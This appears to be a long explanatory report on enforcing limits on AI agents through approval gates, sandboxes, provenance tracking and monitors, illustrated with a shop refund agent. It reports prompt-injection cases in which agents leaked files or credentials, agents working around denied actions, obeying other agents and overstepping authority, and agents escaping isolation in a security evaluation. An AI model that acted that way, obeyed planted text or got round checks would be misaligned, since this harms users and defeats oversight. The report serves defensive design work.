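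A better refusal message might reduce some of this waste. Sankar and colleagues compared a message saying only that the call had not run with one that also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. The explanation reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of refused actions, up from 5.5%. Overall success was 70.9% with explanations and 68.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The models were small, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and stronger ones may make better use of an explanation.

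Another approach is to give the agent an approved plan to return to after a refusal. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan that software verifies against the policy before any tool runs. The researchers report an average success rate 1.7 times that of the best alternatives they tested, with no policy violations.

### When the agent can ask

Most of these limits refuse an action outright, but an approval gate can also allow one, so the gate need not block a necessary step permanently. The closest evidence comes from rules that require the customer's confirmation before a change. Yu and colleagues found that a missing confirmation caused 84% of the refusals at the retail desk. The agent could ask the customer and try again, and it made almost as many changes with the checks (582) as without them (611), while violations fell from 188 to 40. However, the customer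 was another model that always replied, so the experiment does not account for the hours a real person might take to answer.

Zhu and colleagues also compared harnesses that approve every request automatically with harnesses that send requests to a second model for review. With the reviewer, agents reached 29.2% of the attacker's goals instead of 95.6%, but passed 77.1% of the checks on the user's task instead of 95.4%. This drop in task performance varied widely between harnesses. In Claude Code, agents did about equally well either way, while in Qwen Code they passed 50.0% of the checks with the reviewer and 94.6% without it.

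## When the model decides which actions reach the gate

A check can stop only the actions that reach it. Even if the shop's programmer writes the 500-dollar rule correctly, a rule that applies only to the refund tool won't run when the agent sends a 740-dollar gift card instead. This can happen without the agent trying to avoid the gate, because the model picks a tool at every step and a gift card is a reasonable way to console a customer with a broken coffee machine. Complete mediation, the requirement that every action of the relevant kind pass the check, is at risk wherever the model's choices determine what reaches the gate.

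### When the model has to ask first

The risk is most direct when nobody reviews an action unless the model asks. OpenAI's agents for operating a browser or a computer work this way. They follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains its models to follow such policies and supplies the policy in the system message, which is part of the prompt.

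OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for approval when it should have in 91.0% of relevant actions overall, and in 99.9% to 100% of critical ones such as payments. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the counted failures were not real. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98% for financial transactions and 99% for high-stakes messages. In a general category it scored 93%, about the same as four earlier models in the same comparison, which scored between 91% and 94%.

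These rates are high, but a supervisor doesn't see the misses.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares agents with and without the confirmation policy. The agents worked in simulated offices with email, web browsers and sales software, where OpenAI had planted ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task could be finished safely.

| Unwanted outcome (without policy → with policy) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
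| --- | --- | --- |
| Any kind | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |

The written policy removed about four fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions. Astra, the later model, made far fewer without the policy, and adding it made little difference. Both models still made some unauthorised transactions with the policy in place. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but a fraudster would also try to make the agent's task difficult.

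Long-running agents have more chances to lose track of what they may do. OpenAI's dots are always-on agents that run on Astra. In one test, the limits of their authority often changed between tasks without the user saying so. Increasing the number of intervening tasks from five to ten raised the share of runs in which dots moderately overstepped their authority from 8.6% to 19.7%, though none of the overstepping was severe. In a separate test, dots adapted correctly in all 17 cases in which someone explicitly changed a permission.

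Models also seem to ask the user less often when doing a task than when judging a proposed action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios with a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and had them choose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. It then gave the models 48 of these scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and the option to ask the user a question. Every model asked less often in the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments and 4.2% of its task runs.

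The tasks also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission, so the experiment can't show what caused the drop. Even so, an operator who tests an agent by describing actions and asking whether it would check first may get too favourable a result.

The models did much better with explicit rules. Pochampally gave three of them written policies that settled each case. Their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was 97.3% to 100%. In all six errors, a model asked when it should have acted. If a shop has to rely on the model to ask, it should write a rule like "ask above 500 dollars" rather than "ask if the refund seems risky".

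Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents is sometimes cited as evidence that models ask when they need to. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, on the most complex goals Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. The study calls such pauses "an important form of oversight", in a passage that CFA UK reproduces.

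But few of Claude's pauses seem to have been requests for permission. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists the most common reasons as offering a choice of approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying vague requests (13%). These figures count only the times Claude stopped, so they don't show how often it carried on when it should have stopped. Such misses matter most in complex work, where people oversee less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, among programmers using Anthropic's models directly, some form of human oversight covered 87% of tool calls on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones.

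An agent that does ask for approval can still wrongly assume it was given. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, counts a run as unsafe if the agent treats silence or a pending request as consent, or records consent that it only assumed. It recommends approvals that someone outside the agent can verify.

Letting the model decide when to request approval is much safer if the system refuses unapproved actions by default. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes dialogs in Codex and Gemini CLI that appear when the agent requests wider permissions. If the agent doesn't ask, it keeps its narrow permissions and may fail at the task. The shop could do the same by having its "ask for approval" tool create a record that the payment service requires for any refund above 500 dollars. A missing request would then delay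 the refund instead of letting it through.

### Risk labels and descriptions from the model

Suppose the shop adds a "risk" field to every tool, the model fills it in with "low" or "high", and the harness sends only the calls marked "high" to a supervisor. Even though the harness reads the field correctly every time, the model decides which calls a person sees. A fraudster's delivery note can cause the model to write "low" for a risky call, and the model can also do so by mistake.

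Pochampally's experiment gives some idea of how consistent such labels would be. Some scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as how serious a mistake would be. Raising the stakes reduced how often models acted without asking by 0 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model, yet across all 12 pairs that varied the stakes, it acted without asking just as often when the stakes were high as when they were low.

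The wording of the question also affected how often the models chose to act. Across five equivalent formats, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of acting varied by 52.5 points, while Claude Opus 4.8's varied by 4.2. A shop could therefore change which refunds reach a supervisor by rewording the description of its risk field or switching models, even if the rule stays the same.

This evidence is indirect because the models chose actions and didn't write labels. More than half of the pairs about stakes or reversibility also accidentally changed something else. All three annotators agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, so there may often be no clearly correct label.

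The harness can avoid most of the problem by working out the risk itself from the tool, the amount and the shop's records. It can still use the model's label if the label can only add a review. A 300-dollar refund goes to a supervisor if the model marks it "high", but a 740-dollar refund goes to a supervisor regardless of the label.

A supervisor shouldn't have to rely on the model's description of an action. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that a confirmation describe the action's actual external effect. This is easy for a refund but harder for a shell command, whose effects may not be obvious from its text.

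*Shall We Approve?* (2026) addresses the harder case by giving the reviewer, also a model, both the raw command and a report of its effects. The system keeps the command's results only if the reviewer allows the command. The report can miss effects because a command may set something up to run later, so the reviewer is told not to treat the absence of an observed effect as proof of safety.

### Two routes to the same file

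An operator can put a correct check on one tool and forget that another reaches the same resource. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains how this can happen with files. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading, editing and searching files run inside the Claude Code program. Its shell tool runs commands that can start other programs, such as Python or Git, that open files themselves.

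Different controls cover the two routes. Permission rules for particular files govern the built-in tools. Claude Code also checks shell commands against permission rules, but it does so before a command's programs open any files. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which confines shell commands and every program they start but doesn't cover the built-in Read tool.

Suppose the shop wants to keep its coding agent out of a folder of customer records. It needs to block the folder both in the sandbox and for the built-in tools, even when both controls work as designed. With only the sandbox block, the agent can still open the records with the Read tool, and with only the built-in tools blocked, a program that the agent starts may still open them. The university says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

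A sandbox rule that permits reading overrides one that forbids it, so users can also loosen the sandbox, which they can't do with an administrator's deny rules. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, a Linux system that runs within Windows.

A gap like this can go unnoticed until the model is refused one route and so tries another, as Gemini CLI did when it wrote a forbidden file through the shell. OpenAI tested how often models keep looking for a way to finish a task after a warning such as an "access denied" error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol kept looking in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off its other safeguards.

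The same models behaved much better after a reviewer blocked an action and told them not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs (7.3% in a later version of the test), and Astra never did. The explicit instruction may have helped, but the tests also differed in other ways.

Some actions happen before the gate is running. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws in Claude Code that outsiders reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. Each allowed code to run before the user had consented. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings during start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and ran a program that the settings named. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security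 Research for AI Coding Agents*, confirmed two flaws of this kind in the US government's vulnerability database, including one that could leak login keys.

### Instructions from another agent

The shop's front-desk agent can't issue refunds, so it sends the refunds agent a message: "A supervisor has approved 740 dollars for order 5521." The front-desk agent may have taken this claim from a fraudster's delivery note. But the refunds agent receives it from another of the shop's agents, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it.

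A subagent, which does part of a task for the main agent, can offer some protection by reading untrusted material and passing on only structured facts. But Anthropic warns that if the main agent trusts a subagent's output more than other text because it came from the same system, an attacker who influences the subagent gains that extra trust.

OpenAI tested whether agents follow other agents' instructions when they have no reason to obey them. While doing an ordinary browsing task, the agents could find a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Among runs where the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to communicate in 84% and carried out the unauthorised instruction in 52%. GPT-6 Astra communicated in 27% and carried out none. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released after Astra, communicated in 26% and followed the instruction in 11%.

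OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to bring out this behaviour, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary use. They also do not cover agents that work for the same user in the same harness, as the shop's agents do. OpenAI says it noticed such agents communicating with each other in internal testing but has not measured how often they do.

A person can pass on a harmful instruction in the same way. In February 2026, during a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to send the employee's cloud login details to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's defences in the model check for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. The company concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have prevented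 the leak.

The shop's gate should therefore ignore such claims and check the recorded approval, as it would with a single agent. Rashidi describes two research systems that limit what agents can do with borrowed authority. SEAgent treats this as a confused deputy problem and tracks how agents and tools influence one another. PORTICO gives an agent a permission token for one part of a task and revokes it when that part is finished, so that a later instruction can't use it.

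### Putting the limit where the routes meet

Operators can't realistically list every route a model might take. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public software projects, in which 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists could fail, depending on the kind of bypass. Operators can instead put the limit at a point that every route to the resource has to pass through.

One such point is the credential, the password or token that gives access to a service. If the agent's login to the gift-card supplier can't spend more than 50 dollars, that limit applies whichever tool uses the login. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, the simulated computer in which the agent's code runs. The virtual machine receives a single-session token with fewer rights, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's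 own login.

The file system is another. Code running in Cowork's virtual machine can reach only the folders the user has shared, plus one for Claude's own settings. A shared folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. In the last case, no program in the virtual machine can delete the files, whatever command started it.

For agents that use websites, the common point where actions can be checked is the network. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, a sandbox that checks the browser's requests rather than the agent's clicks and typing. A website may have many buttons that lead to the same purchase, but the purchase happens only when a request reaches the site's server.

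The receiving service can also run the gate. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of merging new code into a protected branch, the official copy of a program that others rely on. A reviewer examines the changes and test results before the merge, and the system records the decision and enforces it at the merge. The agent can write the code with any tool, because none of those tools can change the official copy without the merge.

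Limits like these reduce how many questions an operator needs to ask. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that let the agent write inside its working folder but blocked network access by default, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

It still matters who can grant exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive planted instruction or a careless click can get a command run without the sandbox. In Cowork's original design, nothing in the system could grant such an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's reasoning loop out of the virtual machine because a failure at start-up had made the whole product unusable, but it kept code running inside. It also moved locally installed tool servers outside, and treats them like any other software the user chooses to install. An operator who relies on the virtual machine has to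 limit those servers separately.

A check close to the resource covers more routes but may have less information about each request. If the shop's agent and its supervisors use the same login, the payment service can't distinguish the agent's refunds from theirs. The agent needs its own login so that the service can apply a stricter rule to its refunds.

### Harm through a permitted channel

Cowork has a list of internet addresses it may contact, which has to include Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that data could leak through that service. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key to an Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network check allowed the upload because the address was on the list.

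Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now calls an approved address a "capability grant", because approving the address also gives the agent every function available there. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a check inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry that session's own token. Its servers couldn't easily have done this check, since a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's.

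The shop's payment service has the same weakness if it checks only the amount. A refund of 480 dollars passes the rule even if the money goes to a fraudster's card. The service should also require that refunds go back to the card used to pay for the order and never exceed the original price.

In this case and the security exercise with the employee, data left through a connection that the system permitted. Anthropic observes that the widely used isolation software in its products held up, while the network check it had written itself failed. Isolation also meant that some customers' security software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing inside the virtual machine.

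Isolation can also fail outright. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation got past their isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and network controls. More capable models may make such failures more likely. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, which tests models against the kinds of software that sandboxes depend on, GPT-6 Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, including one of three network proxies. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against one target.

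A rule at the payment service would still hold if an agent escaped onto the shop's network, as long as the shop keeps supervisors' logins off any machine the agent could reach.

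## What a fixed rule cannot judge

Even if the shop sends every refund, gift card and shell command through a check in code, the check can still return the wrong result. It uses the proposed action and some stored data, and sometimes neither contains the fact that makes the action harmful.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the limits of such checks in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that watch a program's steps one at a time and stop the program if its next step would break the policy. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens.

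More precisely, a policy is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a step after which nothing can bring the run back into compliance. Write a run as a sequence of steps σ, and its first *i* steps as σ[..*i*]. If σ breaks the policy, there must be some *i* such that σ[..*i*] followed by any steps also breaks it. The rule "no refund above 500 dollars without a recorded approval" is a safety property. Once an unapproved 740-dollar refund has gone out, nothing the agent does next can make the run comply, so a monitor can enforce the rule by stopping the agent just before it issues the refund.

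The limit exists because the monitor can check only the steps so far in a single run. "Every customer with a broken machine eventually gets a refund" is not a safety property, because however long a customer has waited, the agent could still pay tomorrow. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it. Adding a deadline in seconds turns the rule into a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it, because the deadline can pass even after the monitor stops the program.

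The monitor also cannot enforce rules about what the agent's output reveals. Whether a reply to one customer gives away something about another depends on what the agent would have written if the other customer's data had been different, and the monitor can check only the run that took place.

Operators can work around this by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. This rule prevents the file from leaking through a message, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

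Analysing a program before it runs doesn't remove the difficulty, by an argument that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any given script would ever send out the customer list. A programmer could then write a script that runs the checker on the script's own text, sends the list if the answer is "no", and does nothing if the answer is "yes". Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. A real checker can still clear many simple scripts correctly, as long as it rejects those it can't decide.

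### Limits on one refund and on the total

The shop's verdict function adds up the refunds on each order, so a fraudster can't split one large refund into small ones. But a fraudster with three orders can claim 400 dollars on each. Every claim is below 500 dollars and is the only one on its order, so the function allows all three and the shop pays 1,200 dollars. To catch this, the function also has to add up refunds by customer:

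```
if args.amount > 500:                        return ASK
recent = state.refunded_to(customer, last_24_hours)
if recent + args.amount > 500:               return ASK
```

The first claim passes. The second would bring the customer's total to 800 dollars, so the function sends it to a supervisor.

*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) compared a check that had a memory with one that didn't, using the same scoring and thresholds for both. Each check received the same 500 requests, each acceptable by itself. The check with memory approved two. The check without memory approved all 500, which was certain in advance because it had to treat every request as if it were the only one.

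*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a check with memory against models that tried to split up a forbidden transfer. The system turns each proposed action into a logical formula, and a solver determines whether the action would break any of a fixed set of rules. It let no forbidden transfers through and blocked no legitimate ones, and the calculation took 0.44 milliseconds. These results come from one kind of transfer task, and the guarantee depends on the formula describing the action correctly.

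A check against a running total can fail when several agents draw on the same budget. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily budget of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Both checks read a total of 9 and allow the transfer, so the team spends 11. Processing each agent's calls one at a time wouldn't prevent this, because the two calls come from different agents that share only the budget.

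Human approval lengthens the gap between the budget check and the payment. A supervisor may take an hour to approve a payment, and other payments can use up the budget in that hour. The system can check the budget again before paying, in which case it may refuse a payment the supervisor has approved, or it can reserve the money while the supervisor decides. Locking the whole system during the wait would also prevent overspending, but it would delay every other payment. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, protects only the budget or stock that a rule depends on. In a scripted purchasing test with no language model, it avoided violations that two existing tools allowed.

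Someone also has to choose which claims count toward the total. With a limit of 500 dollars per customer per day, a fraudster can collect 15,000 dollars in 30 days without a supervisor seeing any of the claims, and a second customer account doubles that. Applying the same limit over a longer period catches more fraud but also sends supervisors more claims from honest customers with two broken appliances.

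Some harmful sequences of actions involve no quantity that a rule could total. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may read a confidential document and send messages to outsiders. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent leak the document. Schneider's rule against sending after reading would prevent this, but it would also block many harmless messages. A rule that blocks fewer of them has to consider what the message contains and where that content came from.

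### Who supplied the account number

The shop's agent also pays suppliers. It outputs a call to pay 300 dollars for March's coffee beans, with an account number. If the number came from the shop's own supplier list, the payment is probably fine. If it came from an email saying that the supplier has changed banks, the payment may be going to a fraudster. The call can be identical in both cases, so the check needs provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and what influenced it.

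CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps such a record. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the parts fit together. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice in the inbox.

1. A planning model receives the user's request, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and pay.
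2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To get the account number, the interpreter gives the email to a second model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores that model's answer as a variable, with tags that record the sources of the value and who may read it. The planning model never receives the email's text.
5. Before paying, the interpreter runs a policy function on the arguments and their tags. The shop's policy could require account numbers to come from the supplier list, and this one came from an email, so the interpreter refuses the payment.

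An instruction hidden in the email can't add a payment, because the planning model wrote the program without reading the email. It can still make the second model return the fraudster's account number, so the tags are necessary. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agents, gives a similar case, where the second model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address keeps its "untrusted" tag wherever the program passes it.

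CaMeL provides strong protection but can prevent the agent from finishing its work. *Kairos* tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and email while planted text tries to redirect them. With an agent running on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 0.2%. But the agent completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites a completion rate of 77% on AgentDojo for CaMeL. Nobody was available to approve blocked actions in the *Kairos* test, which may explain part of the difference.

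CaMeL also takes more time and computing than an ordinary agent. Its developers reported that it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that handling ten emails can take more than ten seconds. It reports that reusing safe plans and replacing the second model with ordinary code for structured data cut tokens and delay by up to half. Neither change helps when the steps aren't known in advance. If a user asks the agent to read a complaint and do whatever it takes to settle it, the planning model can write little of the plan before anyone opens the complaint.

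The tags also have to stay attached when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that if an agent copies the account number into an English message, the next agent's planning model receives it as part of its instructions, with no tag. The paper proposes sending such values in a separate field with their tags.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, which tracks provenance without needing a plan. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result in a graph, with arrows from each event to the later events it may have influenced. The operator writes rules in Datalog, a logic language from database research. A set of rules against leaks could read as follows:

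- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that carries a secret.
- FORGE must block a message to an outsider if the message is tainted and carries a secret.

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction, then reads a confidential file, then tries to email an outsider. The labels on the document and the file both spread along the arrows to the email, so FORGE blocks it. The rules for spreading labels are recursive, so they work across any number of steps.

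Nobody can tell which parts of a model's context shaped a particular output, so FORGE treats each output as depending on everything the model had received. A strict rule based on this blocks almost every consequential action once the agent has read a stranger's text. Palumbo and colleagues compared such a rule with a looser policy, which checks whether the user asked for the action and where its destination came from. They tested both on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent. In all three conditions below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

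| Extra defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FORGE with the strict rule | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with the looser policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The looser policy let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks as the strict one and was almost as secure. It still prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do. In a separate customer-service test, FORGE's decisions typically took less than a millisecond. On AgentDojo, the looser policy lengthened the average run from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds.

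FORGE can also check where an approval came from. Palumbo and colleagues tested it on a drug-safety system with five agents. An agent had to get approval in its current session before querying a government database. When this rule was only an instruction, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. When FORGE enforced it, they made none. The agents reached the right answer in every trial, with or without FORGE. The average trial took 67 seconds with FORGE instead of 59, because blocked agents went back for approval and tried again.

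A blunter approach is to withdraw tools as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* includes a computer-checked proof about when this works. It compares the agent with a hypothetical copy that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys planted instructions. The agent counts as secure if it leaks only secrets that the copy also leaks. This definition allows intended disclosures. For example, a calendar assistant that sends its user's free times to anyone who asks for a meeting is secure even if planted text triggers the reply, because an ordinary request would have got the same answer.

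The theorem shows that every plan is secure in this sense if the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call, does so no later than the first untrusted read, and never gives the tools back. The timing is essential because if the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses its sending tool, text planted in the email can make the agent send the secret before the tool is withdrawn.

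The proof holds only if each injection can trigger just one tool call, the attacker can't time the agent's messages (though it can read them), and the model's obedience doesn't depend on the secrets. The agent must also have fixed a plan before reading anything untrusted, so the theorem doesn't cover agents like the shop's, whose model chooses every step. Withdrawing tools also prevents an agent that has to answer an email from doing so after reading it. The definition of security doesn't count that loss, so even a monitor that refuses everything would satisfy it.

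Asking the user for approval lets the agent keep its tools, as long as each approval applies only to the exact message. Private data can then get out only if it happens to match the approved text. An attacker who can time the reply may still learn whether the two matched, because a match would let the attacker's planted call send the message one step early.

### What a command will do

A refund call includes its amount, but a shell command such as `python tidy.py` doesn't show what the script does, and the same command can have different effects at different times. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and runs the upload command again. The two upload commands are identical, but the second sends out the inventory. A rule that checks only the command's text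 has to allow both or block both.

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's calls to the operating system, such as those to open a file or a connection, and holds any outgoing network request in a proxy. From these records it works out a series of simple actions, such as "copy" or "upload", and updates the label on each file. When the agent copies the inventory over the report, the report takes on the inventory's "sensitive" label. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both. In the example, it allows the first upload and blocks the second.

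Tether can't reconstruct exactly how a program moves data, because that problem is undecidable in general. Instead, if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This causes false alarms when, for instance, a search through many files opens the secret ones along with the rest. Tether then treats any file the search writes as containing secrets, even if none were copied.

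On recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks in its scope and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. The scope left out runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but not yet analyse. The developers also refined the policy using runs from these benchmarks, so an operator with different work would probably see more false alarms. Even a 4.7% rate is high when attacks are rare. If one run in 10,000 were an attack, Tether would stop about 470 harmless runs for each attack.

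The tracing software slowed the experiments noticeably. Sistla and colleagues also tested Tether against an AI attacker, and 40% of the attacker's attempts succeeded at first. Some succeeded because Tether did not account for one of the ways a file can have two names. After repairs the rate fell to zero, though on only ten tasks.

Sometimes a command's effects are fully visible but their purpose isn't. In an example from *Kairos*, an online guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs every time someone saves a version of the project. Many projects have such scripts, so refusing the change would block ordinary work. Allowing it could leave a malicious script in place.

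Kairos therefore has a third verdict, "defer", which keeps the change in a staging area that only the agent can use and lets the agent carry on. When the agent later saves a version, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The policy blocks that request, and a reviewer discards the script based on this evidence. The reviewer can be a person, but in the tests it was a language model.

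Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only stop a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can hold actions back and release them later. Suppose the shop requires an entry in the accounts for every refund. The run breaks this rule from the moment of the refund until the entry is made. A monitor that can only stop the agent must either forbid the refund or risk that the entry is never made. A monitor that can hold actions back keeps the refund on hold until the agent submits the entry, then releases both.

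On AgentDojo, Kairos cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as with no defence. When the developers removed deferral and made Kairos refuse every action the policy couldn't decide, the agent completed only 42.7%, and security did not measurably improve. Kairos used 17.7% more tokens in ordinary runs and 33.6% more under attack, and added about two milliseconds to each file operation. The benchmark's tools were simulated, so these results don't test the isolation around a real agent.

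Kairos did less well on longer, open-ended tasks because later steps often depended on something it was holding. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of these tasks, compared with a published figure of 55.5% without a defence. On a third benchmark, an attacker that kept rewriting its planted text succeeded 8.8% of the time. Those successes came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

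Kairos can let an agent work with a staged file because the file stays within the operator's control, but a message to an outside party can't be tried out this way. The recipient can answer only an email that really arrived, so a monitor can't pretend to send one, wait for the answer, and then decide that it should never have been sent, as Ligatti and colleagues observe.

The monitor can still delay a message. Kairos does this by holding the request and giving the agent a stand-in reply, which works if the agent needs only a confirmation. The shop could hold an apology to a customer until the agent has finished the case. But if the agent asks a supplier whether a machine is under warranty, no stand-in can supply the answer, so someone has to decide whether to send the question before it goes out. Delay can also change what an action does, for example if the agent is accepting an offer that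 expires at noon.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Suppose the maker of the coffee machine recalls it on Tuesday because it can catch fire. On Wednesday a customer reports a broken one, and the shop's agent sends out a replacement of the same model from stock. The replacement is worth 180 dollars and is the customer's first. The address comes from the shop's own records, and the order does what it appears to do. A manager would have stopped the order, but it passes every check because nobody wrote a rule about recalled stock.

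Allowing only listed actions doesn't solve this, because sending replacements is on the list. The programmer forgot a circumstance in which sending them becomes dangerous.

Tether's developers ran into the same problem in code. An attacker can get the agent to make a malicious change to a file it is supposed to edit without breaking any rule about files, labels or connections. To recognise the attack, someone has to understand the code. Sistla and colleagues say no formal monitor can handle this category, in which they place 28.2% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other.

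Operators can narrow the gap by adding knowledge of their own field to the rules. Arunkumar and colleagues did this for agents that schedule engine maintenance. Such an agent might order urgent work on a healthy engine because of an estimate that the engine has only three cycles of use left. The agent is allowed to use the tool and the data comes from a legitimate source, but the estimate is wrong. Their monitor, ConfGuard, adds a rule from physics that an engine's remaining life never goes up and falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. In simulated engine data, this reduced their measure of how far a hidden attacker could get with healthy engines from 0.529 to 0.046, while sending 2.7% of clean readings to a person. But the rules covered only the work's urgency and a few limits on the order, so ConfGuard didn't stop an attacker who left the urgency alone and changed other details of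 the order.

Formal proof doesn't supply missing rules either. Sistla and colleagues proved that Tether's policy satisfies seven requirements in runs of any length, but they had to think of them first. Agenra's verified core likewise enforces whatever policy it has, even an incomplete one. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that if a policy leaves out a condition, FORGE can't recover it.

FORGE can use a language model to translate an English handbook into rules. Its developers recommend then checking that every requirement in the handbook has a rule and every rule has a basis in the handbook. This check can catch translation mistakes, but if the handbook doesn't mention recalls, the rules won't either.

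Someone who knows about the recall could catch the mistake. A model reviewer that tries to infer what the shop would want might also catch it, if given news of the recall. But one of them has to receive the order first, and the shop's rules send only refunds above 500 dollars to a supervisor.

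## How well people decide at the gate

Suppose the order for a recalled coffee machine does reach a supervisor. The harness holds the order until the supervisor answers. The supervisor has already approved forty ordinary requests that morning and approves this one too. The gate has worked as designed, but its code can't ensure that the supervisor thinks about a request before answering.

### One dangerous command in each session

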